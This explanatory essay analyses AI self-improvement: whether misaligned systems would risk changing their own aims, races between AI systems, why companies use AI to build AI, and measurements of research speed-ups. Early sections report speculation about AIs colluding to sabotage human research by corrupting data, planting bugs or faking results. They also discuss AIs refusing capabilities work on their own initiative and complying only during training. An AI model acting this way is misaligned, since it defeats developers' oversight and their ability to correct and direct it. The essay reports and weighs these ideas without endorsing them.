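Some improvements involve little change to a system's aims, such as running on faster chips, gathering better information or working as many copies at once. Salib expects even these to cause problems. If each copy had a self-referential aim, such as "maximise the metal that I bend", the copies would compete for metal. He thinks such aims are likely because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. Getting faster hardware might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice. He adds that a human mind running at enormous speed would have such a different life from the original person that its priorities might change.

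The reply about copies is good if a system's aims refer to itself, but a system could also delete each copy after a short task, before the copy had time to become a rival. The reply about speed seems strained for a chip that is twice as fast. When readers pressed the point, Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk and suggested that "self-improvement" should cover only those that could plausibly cause unplanned changes in a system's goals. He expects the safer improvements to bring smaller gains. If he is wrong, a system could become dangerous through those alone, without making the kind it has reason to fear.

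A system could also improve itself in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay about trustworthy systems, proposes that each generation align only a slightly more capable successor. An AI may also find it easier than people do to interpret an AI mind. This approach doesn't require the first system to share human values, so a misaligned system could use it too. But small errors add up. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its aims intact, the chance that they survive 50 generations is about 61%. At 90% per generation, it is about 0.5%.

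A system might also accept a serious risk of losing its aims. In the Digitopoly blog post *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), Gans argued that the paper clip AI would need to be 100% certain of keeping control before it improved itself. A critic in *AI and the paperclip problem* disagreed. If the AI stays in its factory, it will make a billion clips, while a superintelligent successor with the same aim would make a hundred billion billion. If the AI values every clip equally, any chance of success above one in a hundred billion makes the attempt worthwhile. The critic added that people can be more patient because they share most of their values and somebody else may solve alignment first, whereas the paper clip AI knows that nobody else will build its successor.

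Few real systems would value the outcomes so evenly, but Shulman's rule for weighing a gamble against cooperation also covers those that don't. If a system values a successor that shares its aims at 100, one that doesn't at 0, and its present situation at 50, it should improve itself only if it has at least a 50% chance of keeping its aims. If a rival is about to overtake it, or its developers are about to replace it, staying as it is might be worth only 5, so a 5% chance is enough. The risk of a successor with different aims therefore deters a secure system much more than a threatened one.

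By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs that can improve themselves to do so, as they argue in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They disagree with Salib less than they seem to, because they have in mind a time when an AI can understand and edit its own parameters, or design a more comprehensible system. Such an AI would be well on the way to aligning its successor, so Salib would also expect it to go ahead. Their stronger challenge to him is that an AI may regard some of its present aims as flaws and want to replace them. An AI with something like curiosity, for instance, could replace it with a dispassionate calculation of the value of information. Gallow found only a slight bias towards preserving present desires, so such changes remain quite possible.

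### Races between systems

If most systems hold back, the few that don't will improve faster, and over time they will be the ones that matter. *Self-improvement races*, a blog post by Caspar Oesterheld for the Center on Long-Term Risk, analyzes this problem. A system that accepts changes that will probably work can find improvements more easily than one that accepts only changes that are certain to work, because it has more to choose from.

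Rice's theorem states that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as pursuing a particular aim. A system could still prove that some particular changes are safe and make only those. But when a system's aims lie in billions of trained parameters, hardly any change comes with such a proof, and it is much easier to test a change and keep it if it seems to work.

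In a hypothetical example, one AI system makes only changes proven to preserve its aims and becomes 5% more capable each month. Another accepts any change that passes a test and gains 10% a month, with a 5% risk each month that its aims shift. After a year, the first system is 1.8 times as capable as when it started, and the second is 3.1 times as capable. The second has only a 54% chance of still having its original aims, but it is well ahead whether or not they have shifted. A careful system that expects this has a reason to lower its own standards. If all careful systems do so, the winner may be a system with aims that none of the original competitors had.

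Oesterheld thinks AI systems might race harder than people do. Two countries usually have more in common with each other than either has with an uncontrolled AI, so each should prefer a rival's victory to a disaster. Two AIs may have nothing in common. If an AI considers losing to its rival as bad as a disaster that defeats its own aims, it has little reason to be careful. But Oesterheld also notes that AIs may be better than people at negotiating compromises.

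Salib puts much more weight on cooperation. AI systems might show one another their code so that each could check what the others intend, and exact copies could predict one another by examining themselves. At first, only a few systems might be capable of self-improvement, and the earliest would have no others to coordinate with. Together, AI systems might also stop people from building stronger ones by corrupting research data, planting bugs or faking results. They would have a motive that people lack, since developers usually stop running old models when better ones arrive.

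Salib grants that one system may be unable to understand another's code, but this is only part of the difficulty with systems showing each other their code. A system that could read a rival's aims in its parameters could probably read its own, and would then be close to solving alignment. It would no longer need to fear its successors, so it would have less reason to join a pact against building them. Copies of the same system could cooperate without reading each other's code, but competing companies don't build copies of each other's systems.

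In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim addresses future AI systems. He warns that a model that helps its company build a better one is training its own replacement, and that the companies that move fastest will take the least care over the replacement's goals. One reader described a tabletop exercise in which people played AIs. The AIs, all misaligned, refused to improve themselves rapidly because they doubted that they could control the result. This is weak evidence about machines, though it does show that people find the argument persuasive when they play the AI's part. Another reader expected AIs to reason, as companies do, that if they refuse, some other company's AI will go ahead. A third thought that more capable systems would see the danger more clearly than people do, and so would find it easier to agree to stop.

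### Improvement on other people's orders

The debate is only about what a system would choose. Salib notes that improvement driven by people isn't *self*-improvement in his sense. Companies want better models and don't need the old model's approval. The system in Conitzer's informal trial took on the job of improving its small model with apparent enthusiasm, though a model that weak was no threat to it.

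In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib said that the leading companies were deliberately building systems to be good at AI research. A model can contribute to AI development even without being good at research, for instance by writing text that its developers use to train the next model. Salib also warned that an AI only slightly more capable than people might solve alignment before they do, which would end its reluctance to improve itself.

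Manheim concedes that if a system refused, its developers could keep trying until a version complied, or punish refusal. One reply to his post points out that methods for catching AIs that deliberately underperform would work just as well against a principled refusal. Another suggests that training might not easily remove the refusal, since a system that can tell training from real work may learn to comply only in training. Training could also unintentionally make refusal less likely, because a system rewarded for productive research is under pressure to believe that existing alignment methods are good enough.

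Developers could build a narrow system that excels at AI research as a chess engine excels at chess, without being aware of having any aims. Such a system would have no reason to decline to improve itself. Salib considers the prospect extremely dangerous and thinks people should devote significant safety resources to preventing anyone from building one.

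## Why companies use AI to build better AI

Whether or not an AI system would choose to improve itself, companies have ordinary business reasons for giving it research work.

### Selling an hour of work or using it

A developer's computers can run only so many copies of its model at once. The developer can sell an hour of a copy's work to customers or use that hour to help its own staff build the next model. Selling the hour brings in money now, while using it for research pays off only if the next model arrives sooner or is better.

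Suppose, with invented figures, that a company makes $10 million a day from its current model, and that its next model is 180 days away and will make $30 million a day. If the company sells all its capacity, it makes $1.8 billion over the 180 days. If it uses a tenth of its capacity for research instead, it makes $9 million a day until the new model is ready. If that research saves nine days, the company makes $9 million a day for 171 days and $30 million a day for nine, or about $1.81 billion in total. Using that tenth for research therefore earns more than selling it if the research shortens the schedule by at least 5%.

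Whether the research pays off depends heavily on how much more the next model will earn. If that model would make only $12 million a day, the research would have to save 60 days to break even. Competition makes the research easier to justify. If a rival's better model has already cut the profit on the present model to $2 million a day, and the next one would still make $30 million, saving a day and a half is more than enough. A company that has fallen behind gives up little profit by moving capacity from sales to research, provided it can still pay its bills.

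The example leaves out the cost of computing power for experiments, which makes research more expensive. It also leaves out the lasting gains from research, since a better training method helps with every later model. Returns probably diminish as a company adds more copies, because the first copies take the most useful tasks. A company would therefore normally divide its capacity between the two uses.

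One reason companies use AI to build better AI is that human researchers are scarce. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure them from rivals, according to Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*. In the same article, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research put the number of people behind the biggest innovations at perhaps "double digits". If a model could do their work, a company could run a thousand copies of it, which is more than the number of such people it could hire.

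An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives an idea of what it costs to have AI do research. It looked for ways to have a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers score a method by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using roughly $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

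If research hours become valuable enough, a company may prefer not to sell its best model. Transformer's interviewees in 2025 thought secrecy too costly, because a company's valuation depends on investors believing that it has a technical edge. Davidson expected that to change once internal systems drove most of the progress. The blogger exploringchatgpt, in *AI Isn't Just Improving*, summarises a 2026 paper by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for their own use. In November 2026 the evaluator METR traced much of Anthropic's faster progress to models the company had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is only weak evidence of hoarding, because Anthropic had finished training those models between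 July and October, and companies routinely use a model internally while they prepare it for sale.

### Why AI research comes early

AI research is an early target for automation partly because its results are quick to check. A new drug needs years of trials, whereas a change to a program passes or fails its tests in minutes. A model can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that pass, so nobody has to trust its judgement.

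Anthropic tests every model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, so it doesn't carry over to real training, but the comparison between models is fair because they all start with the same code.

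Models do worse where nobody can check the answer quickly, such as when deciding what to try next. Anthropic identified 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher could have done better. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

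AI companies also employ expert users of AI research tools. When an AI system botches an experiment, the person who notices may be able to fix the system, or knows who can. A company that wants to automate accountancy has to find accountants and learn what they do, but as Davidson points out, it already produces the most relevant training data for automating AI research, which is examples of people doing that research.

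Finally, AI that improves a company's research can also help the rest of its business. A cheaper way to train models lowers the cost of everything the company sells, and an agent that writes the company's own code can also be sold to customers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from 2025, improves algorithms, including those used to train the models it runs on. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, OpenAI announced in early 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it built for customers, had helped to build itself. Customers will still pay for such a tool even if it speeds up research less than the company hopes.

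### No single decision

A company can come to use AI to build better AI without anyone deciding to build self-improving AI, because each step saves people time. Anthropic reports that its staff first wrote all their code by hand, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files. Agents there now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

Automating one task also tends to create a need to automate another. Once Claude was writing much of Anthropic's code, people couldn't review it fast enough, so the company added an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Managers approve such tools to clear a backlog, but the tools also remove one more point where a person used to check the AI's code.

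Anthropic argues that breakthroughs in AI come years apart, and that in between researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Current models are best at this kind of work, so a company can use them to build better AI without first building a machine capable of rare flashes of insight. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

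A company can say it isn't trying to build self-improving AI and still take steps toward it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in 2025 that its advanced AI would work within limits and would not have a high degree of autonomy. Yet AI was already writing 20% to 30% of Microsoft's code that year, according to Transformer. Researchers at Meta have proposed that people and machines improve AI together, a goal that Clark, in *Import AI 437*, calls sensible but possibly hard to achieve. It may be hard because companies moving toward full automation also describe their current work as collaboration between people and AI.

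Companies can create a decision point by fixing a threshold in advance. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set one at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Rodriguez mentions no plan to stop at the threshold beyond taking these precautions. METR's best estimate in November was that the company was moving at about 1.9 times its earlier pace. A threshold at full automation would come later, and METR warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that research could speed up substantially before then.

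### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also put the share at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers lines that went into production.

The history of the 90% figure is a reason for caution. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, articles reported that this had happened at Anthropic, but the AI safety group Redwood Research concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that it probably had not.

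The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic believes the real figure was somewhat lower.

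The 26% figure is the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude led in August, up from less than 1% in February. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which rates the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, and none of the work reached AL5.

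Anthropic got these numbers by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorting them into 378 narrow categories, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to judge AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

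The jump from 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than the underlying change. A category counts as "led" only once it crosses a threshold, so many categories could cross within a few months after years of gradual progress. In August, roughly two thirds of the work was one level below that threshold, so the figure could rise quickly again.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that the company planned to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (Axios, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI reported strong progress towards that goal. The "research intern" it announced in September can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI also writes that rapid recursive self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue, and that going ahead must depend on human control and informed democratic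 choices.

Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models builds the next with fewer and fewer people involved, and that the process might be fully automatic by the end of that year and would be by the end of 2027. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", according to the blog post *2027* by therandomarchivist.

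*Beyond Superintelligence*, a trade report from August 2026, describes a new class of start-ups betting on a closed loop in which AI improves the systems used to build AI. It also describes four prominent computer scientists leaving Google that month to automate scientific research. Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI* (2026), published in TIME that October, covers another report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pursue self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

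Announcements like these also attract money and staff, so companies have a reason to exaggerate. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, points out that *When AI builds itself* appeared days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. METR's investigation makes the broad claim much more credible for Anthropic, because METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Nobody has published a comparable outside check of the other companies.

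### Investors and outcomes where money is worthless

Companies need a great deal of outside investment to use AI to build better AI. The economist Miller (2012), in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity*, argued that the risk of catastrophe could make investors more willing to fund such a project.

Miller considers a company trying to build human-level AI, with three possible outcomes. The company may fail and lose its investors' money, or succeed and make them rich. In the third outcome, which Miller calls "foom", its AI improves itself so fast that money loses its value, for example because everyone is dead or because nothing is scarce any more. A small investor, who can't change the chance of any outcome, chooses between the company's shares and a government bond. The shares do better than the bond if the company succeeds and worse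 if it fails. Both are worthless after a foom, so the investor can ignore that possibility when choosing.

Suppose that each dollar in shares returns $5 if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a dollar in bonds returns $1. In these invented plans the chance of success is always 10%:

| Plan | Success | Failure | Foom | Chance of success if money keeps its value | Expected return on $1 of shares if money keeps its value |
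|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% | $0.50 |
| Risky | 10% | 40% | 50% | 20% | $1.00 |
| Reckless | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% | $2.50 |

The investor rejects the safe plan, is indifferent to the risky one and wants the reckless one, even though it is no more likely to succeed. In Muehlhauser's interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller compares this investment to betting that an asteroid will miss the Earth. It makes sense to stake everything on that bet, because if you lose, the money won't matter.

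The investor is also indifferent between a foom that brings paradise and one that kills everybody, since owning shares helps in neither case. If the deadly design is slightly cheaper, it attracts more investment. A safe design can even put investors off, because a company able to create paradise would be tempted to do so instead of making its shareholders rich, and they wouldn't believe its promise to hold back. They would believe that promise from a company whose foom would kill everyone, including its owners. Miller concludes that a company might deliberately make its software incompatible with a known safe design, which would make any accidental foom more likely to be terrible.

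In Miller's account, rivals make each company more willing to choose a bold design. Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful AI is so hard to control that a bold design destroys the world. A company with no rivals that chooses a bold design runs a 50% risk of causing the disaster. If the company has rivals that would have a 90% chance of causing the disaster anyway when control is that hard, its boldness raises the total risk only from 45% to 50%. The company still benefits from a bold design if control turns out to be easy, and each rival can reason the same way.

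The economist Robin Hanson accepted Miller's logic in a reply printed with the chapter, but called its assumptions extreme and unlikely. Miller imagines one company, listed on the stock market, that builds the entire system at once and transforms the world overnight. Hanson expected a whole industry in which many firms each improve a small part. He added that most private firms have a controlling shareholder, who would probably take account of scenarios in which money loses its value. Miller conceded to Muehlhauser that the history of technology supports Hanson's view, and that his own analysis is useless to anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion sufficiently unlikely. He still saw a significant chance that an AI would go from human level to something vastly smarter within days.

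The industry has so far developed more as Hanson expected, with several companies releasing one improved model after another. The effect on share prices also depends on what investors believe. If they put the chance of foom at 1% and the chance of success at 10%, the chance of success without foom, when money keeps its value, is 10.1%, which hardly changes the decision to invest. Ordinary hopes of profit therefore explain most investment in AI, unless many investors are far more pessimistic than they appear. The argument about rivals is harder to dismiss because it also applies to slower disasters and requires only that a company expects others to take the risk if it doesn't.

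Conitzer describes the same reasoning in a neighbour who lights candles because the house is in danger anyway. Miller applies it to individual investors, using the example of a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps a monster that would destroy civilisation. An investor may reason that somebody else will fund the digging if they refuse, so they may as well have a share of the profit.

### The reasons insiders give

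Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, makes a version of the same argument without the profit motive. He co-wrote a paper in *Science* calling for more attention to AI safety, and says he has lost sleep over the question. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he gives three reasons for continuing.

Clune's first reason for building self-improving AI is that the benefits outweigh the risks. Superintelligent AI could cure diseases, provide abundance and free personal education, and let people prosper without wrecking ecosystems. His second is that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. His third is that the technology can make AI safer. Clune works on open-ended algorithms, which look for increasingly hard problems on their own and learn from each one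 (Der Spiegel, 2026). He and his colleagues have used such methods to search automatically for surprising capabilities and failures in leading models, so that developers can fix them.

A company that cared only about winning would give the same reasons, so outsiders learn little about a company's motives from hearing them. The reasons may still be true, but each has a gap that would suit a company intent on racing.

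The argument from benefits rests on a comparison between building the technology and never building it. Most of the benefits would still arrive if the work took five years longer, but they would come too late for people who died in the meantime of diseases the technology could have cured. Anyone arguing for speed has to weigh those deaths against the extra risk of going faster, which Clune's essay doesn't do.

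The argument from inevitability has a similar gap. Even if somebody is bound to build self-improving AI, a talented team that joins in could make it arrive sooner, because a new company adds researchers, money and one more rival for the others to fear. But if every cautious researcher stayed away, people who worry less would do the work. Which effect is larger depends on how much influence cautious researchers have once they join these companies, and Clune gives no evidence on that.

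The claim about safety has the best evidence. Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors was safety research, and the agents did far better than the two people. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. But the same system can work on capabilities, and the company chooses how to divide the system's time between the two.

The sacrifices companies make for safety are therefore better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research on safety, and about 12% of the portion that went to research done by AI itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic says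 Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* adds that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counts work that helps safety and capability equally as capability work. Safety research also often relies more on people than on computers. Anthropic plans to publish the numbers regularly, which would let outsiders see whether the safety share rises as Claude takes over more of the research.

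## Whether a lead in automated AI research grows or leaks away

A company that gets useful research out of its AI can move ahead of its rivals. If the rivals can copy the result within a few months, coming second is only a small disadvantage and may even save money. But if the lead compounds, a small head start could decide who wins. Companies and states would then have much stronger reasons to hurry, and so would a misaligned system that expects a rival to overtake it.

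A lead is also worth more when the whole field moves faster. If one company is three months ahead of another and AI capability grows by 10% a month, the leader's systems are 1.33 times as capable as the follower's. If capability grows by 50% a month, the same three-month lead makes them 3.4 times as capable.

### When AI research speeds itself up

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or computers. Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train an AI model to a given standard. For models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-2, algorithmic efficiency has risen about 700-fold since that system came out in 2019.

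Each improvement in AI makes further progress harder, because researchers tend to find the easy gains first. But it also produces more capable AI, which can take on more of the research. Progress speeds up only if the extra research outweighs the rising difficulty.

To compare the two effects, let *E* be the percentage by which monthly progress rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with staff and computing power fixed. If *E* is 1, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If *E* is above 1, growth accelerates by itself, and if it is below 1, growth slows unless someone keeps adding researchers or computers. Economists find values well below 1 in traditional industries, from farming to computer chips.

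Part of *E* comes from existing software, which can make new software easier or harder to improve, and the rest comes from AI's help with the research. Suppose, with invented figures, that existing software contributes 0.4. *E* is then 0.8 if AI's help adds 0.4, and 1.2 if it adds 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before, which is about 1.15 times when *E* is 0.8 and 0.87 times when *E* is 1.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and shows how far ahead in efficiency a three-month lead puts a company.

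| Doubling | Time needed, *E* = 0.8 | Gap from a three-month lead | Time needed, *E* = 1.2 | Gap from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 1.4-fold | 6 months | 1.4-fold |
| 3rd | 7.9 months | 1.3-fold | 4.5 months | 1.6-fold |
| 6th | 12 months | 1.2-fold | 3 months | 2-fold |

Six doublings, which make the software 64 times as efficient, take 52 months if *E* is 0.8 and 26 months if it is 1.2. If *E* stayed at 1.2 forever, each doubling would be so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into less than four years. In practice, some input would run short and *E* would fall before then.

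The lead in this example stays at three months because both companies follow the same path and the follower reaches each point three months later. The loop changes how much progress each month of the lead represents. For the lead to lengthen, the leader must have more people or computers than the follower, or keep the follower from learning something the leader knows.

*E* can pass 1 at any level of ability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak is growing or dying out. A system far short of superhuman could therefore start a self-sustaining acceleration if it were good at the right parts of research. Good's ultraintelligent machine might not start one if better designs became hard enough to find.

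### How close the loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate each step of the loop. They assume that tripling research effort triples algorithmic efficiency, because both have been tripling about once a year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The loop sustains itself if those seven points then triple the amount of research, which is roughly 15% more research per point.

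They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over those 16 points. By this estimate, the loop would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself.

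This is probably too generous, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The fourfold gain is self-reported and covers only the work people do, while research also needs computers for experiments. If total research effort rose only 1.5-fold over those 16 points, the gain would be under 3% a point, and the loop would have to be about six times as strong to sustain itself. That is within the range of 5 to 10 times estimated by Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion.

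The 9% figure dates from September 2026 and is an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff interviewed about 15 people there and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

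The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends a good deal on the method. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that the 1.4 estimate may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

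METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Staff who answered informal polls put their own productivity at up to 12 times what it would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

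Outsiders can't check much of this assessment because Anthropic had the right to redact it and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that this evidence was removed, and it took no payment from Anthropic. Its conclusion is more credible than a company's own account, but less credible than a finding that other researchers could repeat.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

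A doubled pace doesn't prove that the loop has passed its threshold. The threshold assumes that staff and computing power stay the same, and in 2026 they didn't. In July, for example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. A surge like that can speed up progress for a while even when *E* is below 1, but progress would slow again once the surge ended.

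Doubling the pace of progress also takes much more than twice the research, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first and experiments compete for the same computers. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, cites an estimate by the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra that AI has made Anthropic's research work about ten times faster. Linch thinks a fourfold and then an eightfold speed-up could follow. But if doubling the pace took ten times as much research, then at the same rate of return AI would have to multiply research work by ten again for each further doubling, so quadrupling the pace would take a hundred times as much.

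Cotra's tenfold figure would still bring the loop closer to the threshold than the fourfold one did. Spread over 16 points of the index, a tenfold gain is about 15% a point. But the models Anthropic now uses internally probably score higher than Opus 4.8, and if the real distance is 24 points, the gain is about 10% a point. The answer depends on numbers that only the companies have.

Some observers expect the threshold to come soon. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

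### The parts of research that are hard to score

If AI is speeding up research mainly by doing work with checkable answers, its contribution could stall when that work is done. METR's measurements of publicly available models show uneven progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) rates tasks by how long people take to finish them. In METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every four months. The updated plot adds much longer tasks and shows some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

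In the same investigation, METR gave models tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the harder parts of research with what they call shadow evaluations. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments and internet access. The papers' authors, who had worked on the questions for months, then reviewed its work.

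The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their budget for running the model. When automated reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

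Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some failures don't depend on taste, though. Neither paper met the conference's formal requirements, although the agents had explicit instructions on length. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used several newer, stronger models, including Claude Fable 5, to write follow-ups to published papers, and showed the original authors the results in random order without naming the model. The scientists made 247 criticisms, 133 about major weaknesses. These counts would be more informative alongside counts for papers written by people.

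Records of everyday use point the same way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam notes that OpenAI's models completed only 86% of research tasks without human help even when a person would have needed less than 15 minutes. They reached an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas benchmark scores suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol should reach that rate on tasks of about four hours. Naam grants that the tasks differ, and researchers' requests are often vaguer than test questions. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete at the 80% rate grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, so its models may do better.

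These failures don't rule out a doubled pace at Anthropic. Interviewees there told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with people still choosing what to try. As long as that is true, part of the company's lead is what its people know, and they can take that knowledge elsewhere.

### What computing power and data do to a lead

Extra researchers, human or artificial, need computers to test their ideas. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of its products. If AI agents produce ideas faster than the company can test them, more capable agents add little.

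Some software improvements also help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the computing power used for training multiplied by the smaller of that computing power and the software level. If the software level is 100 and computing power is 50, capability is 50 × 50 = 2,500. Doubling the software level changes nothing, but doubling computing power raises capability to 10,000. In that case, even a brilliant automated researcher would be of little use to a company that couldn't buy more chips.

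Acceleration may also come in spurts, because AI helps with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose a training process has two equally expensive stages and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stays there until AI improves the other stage.

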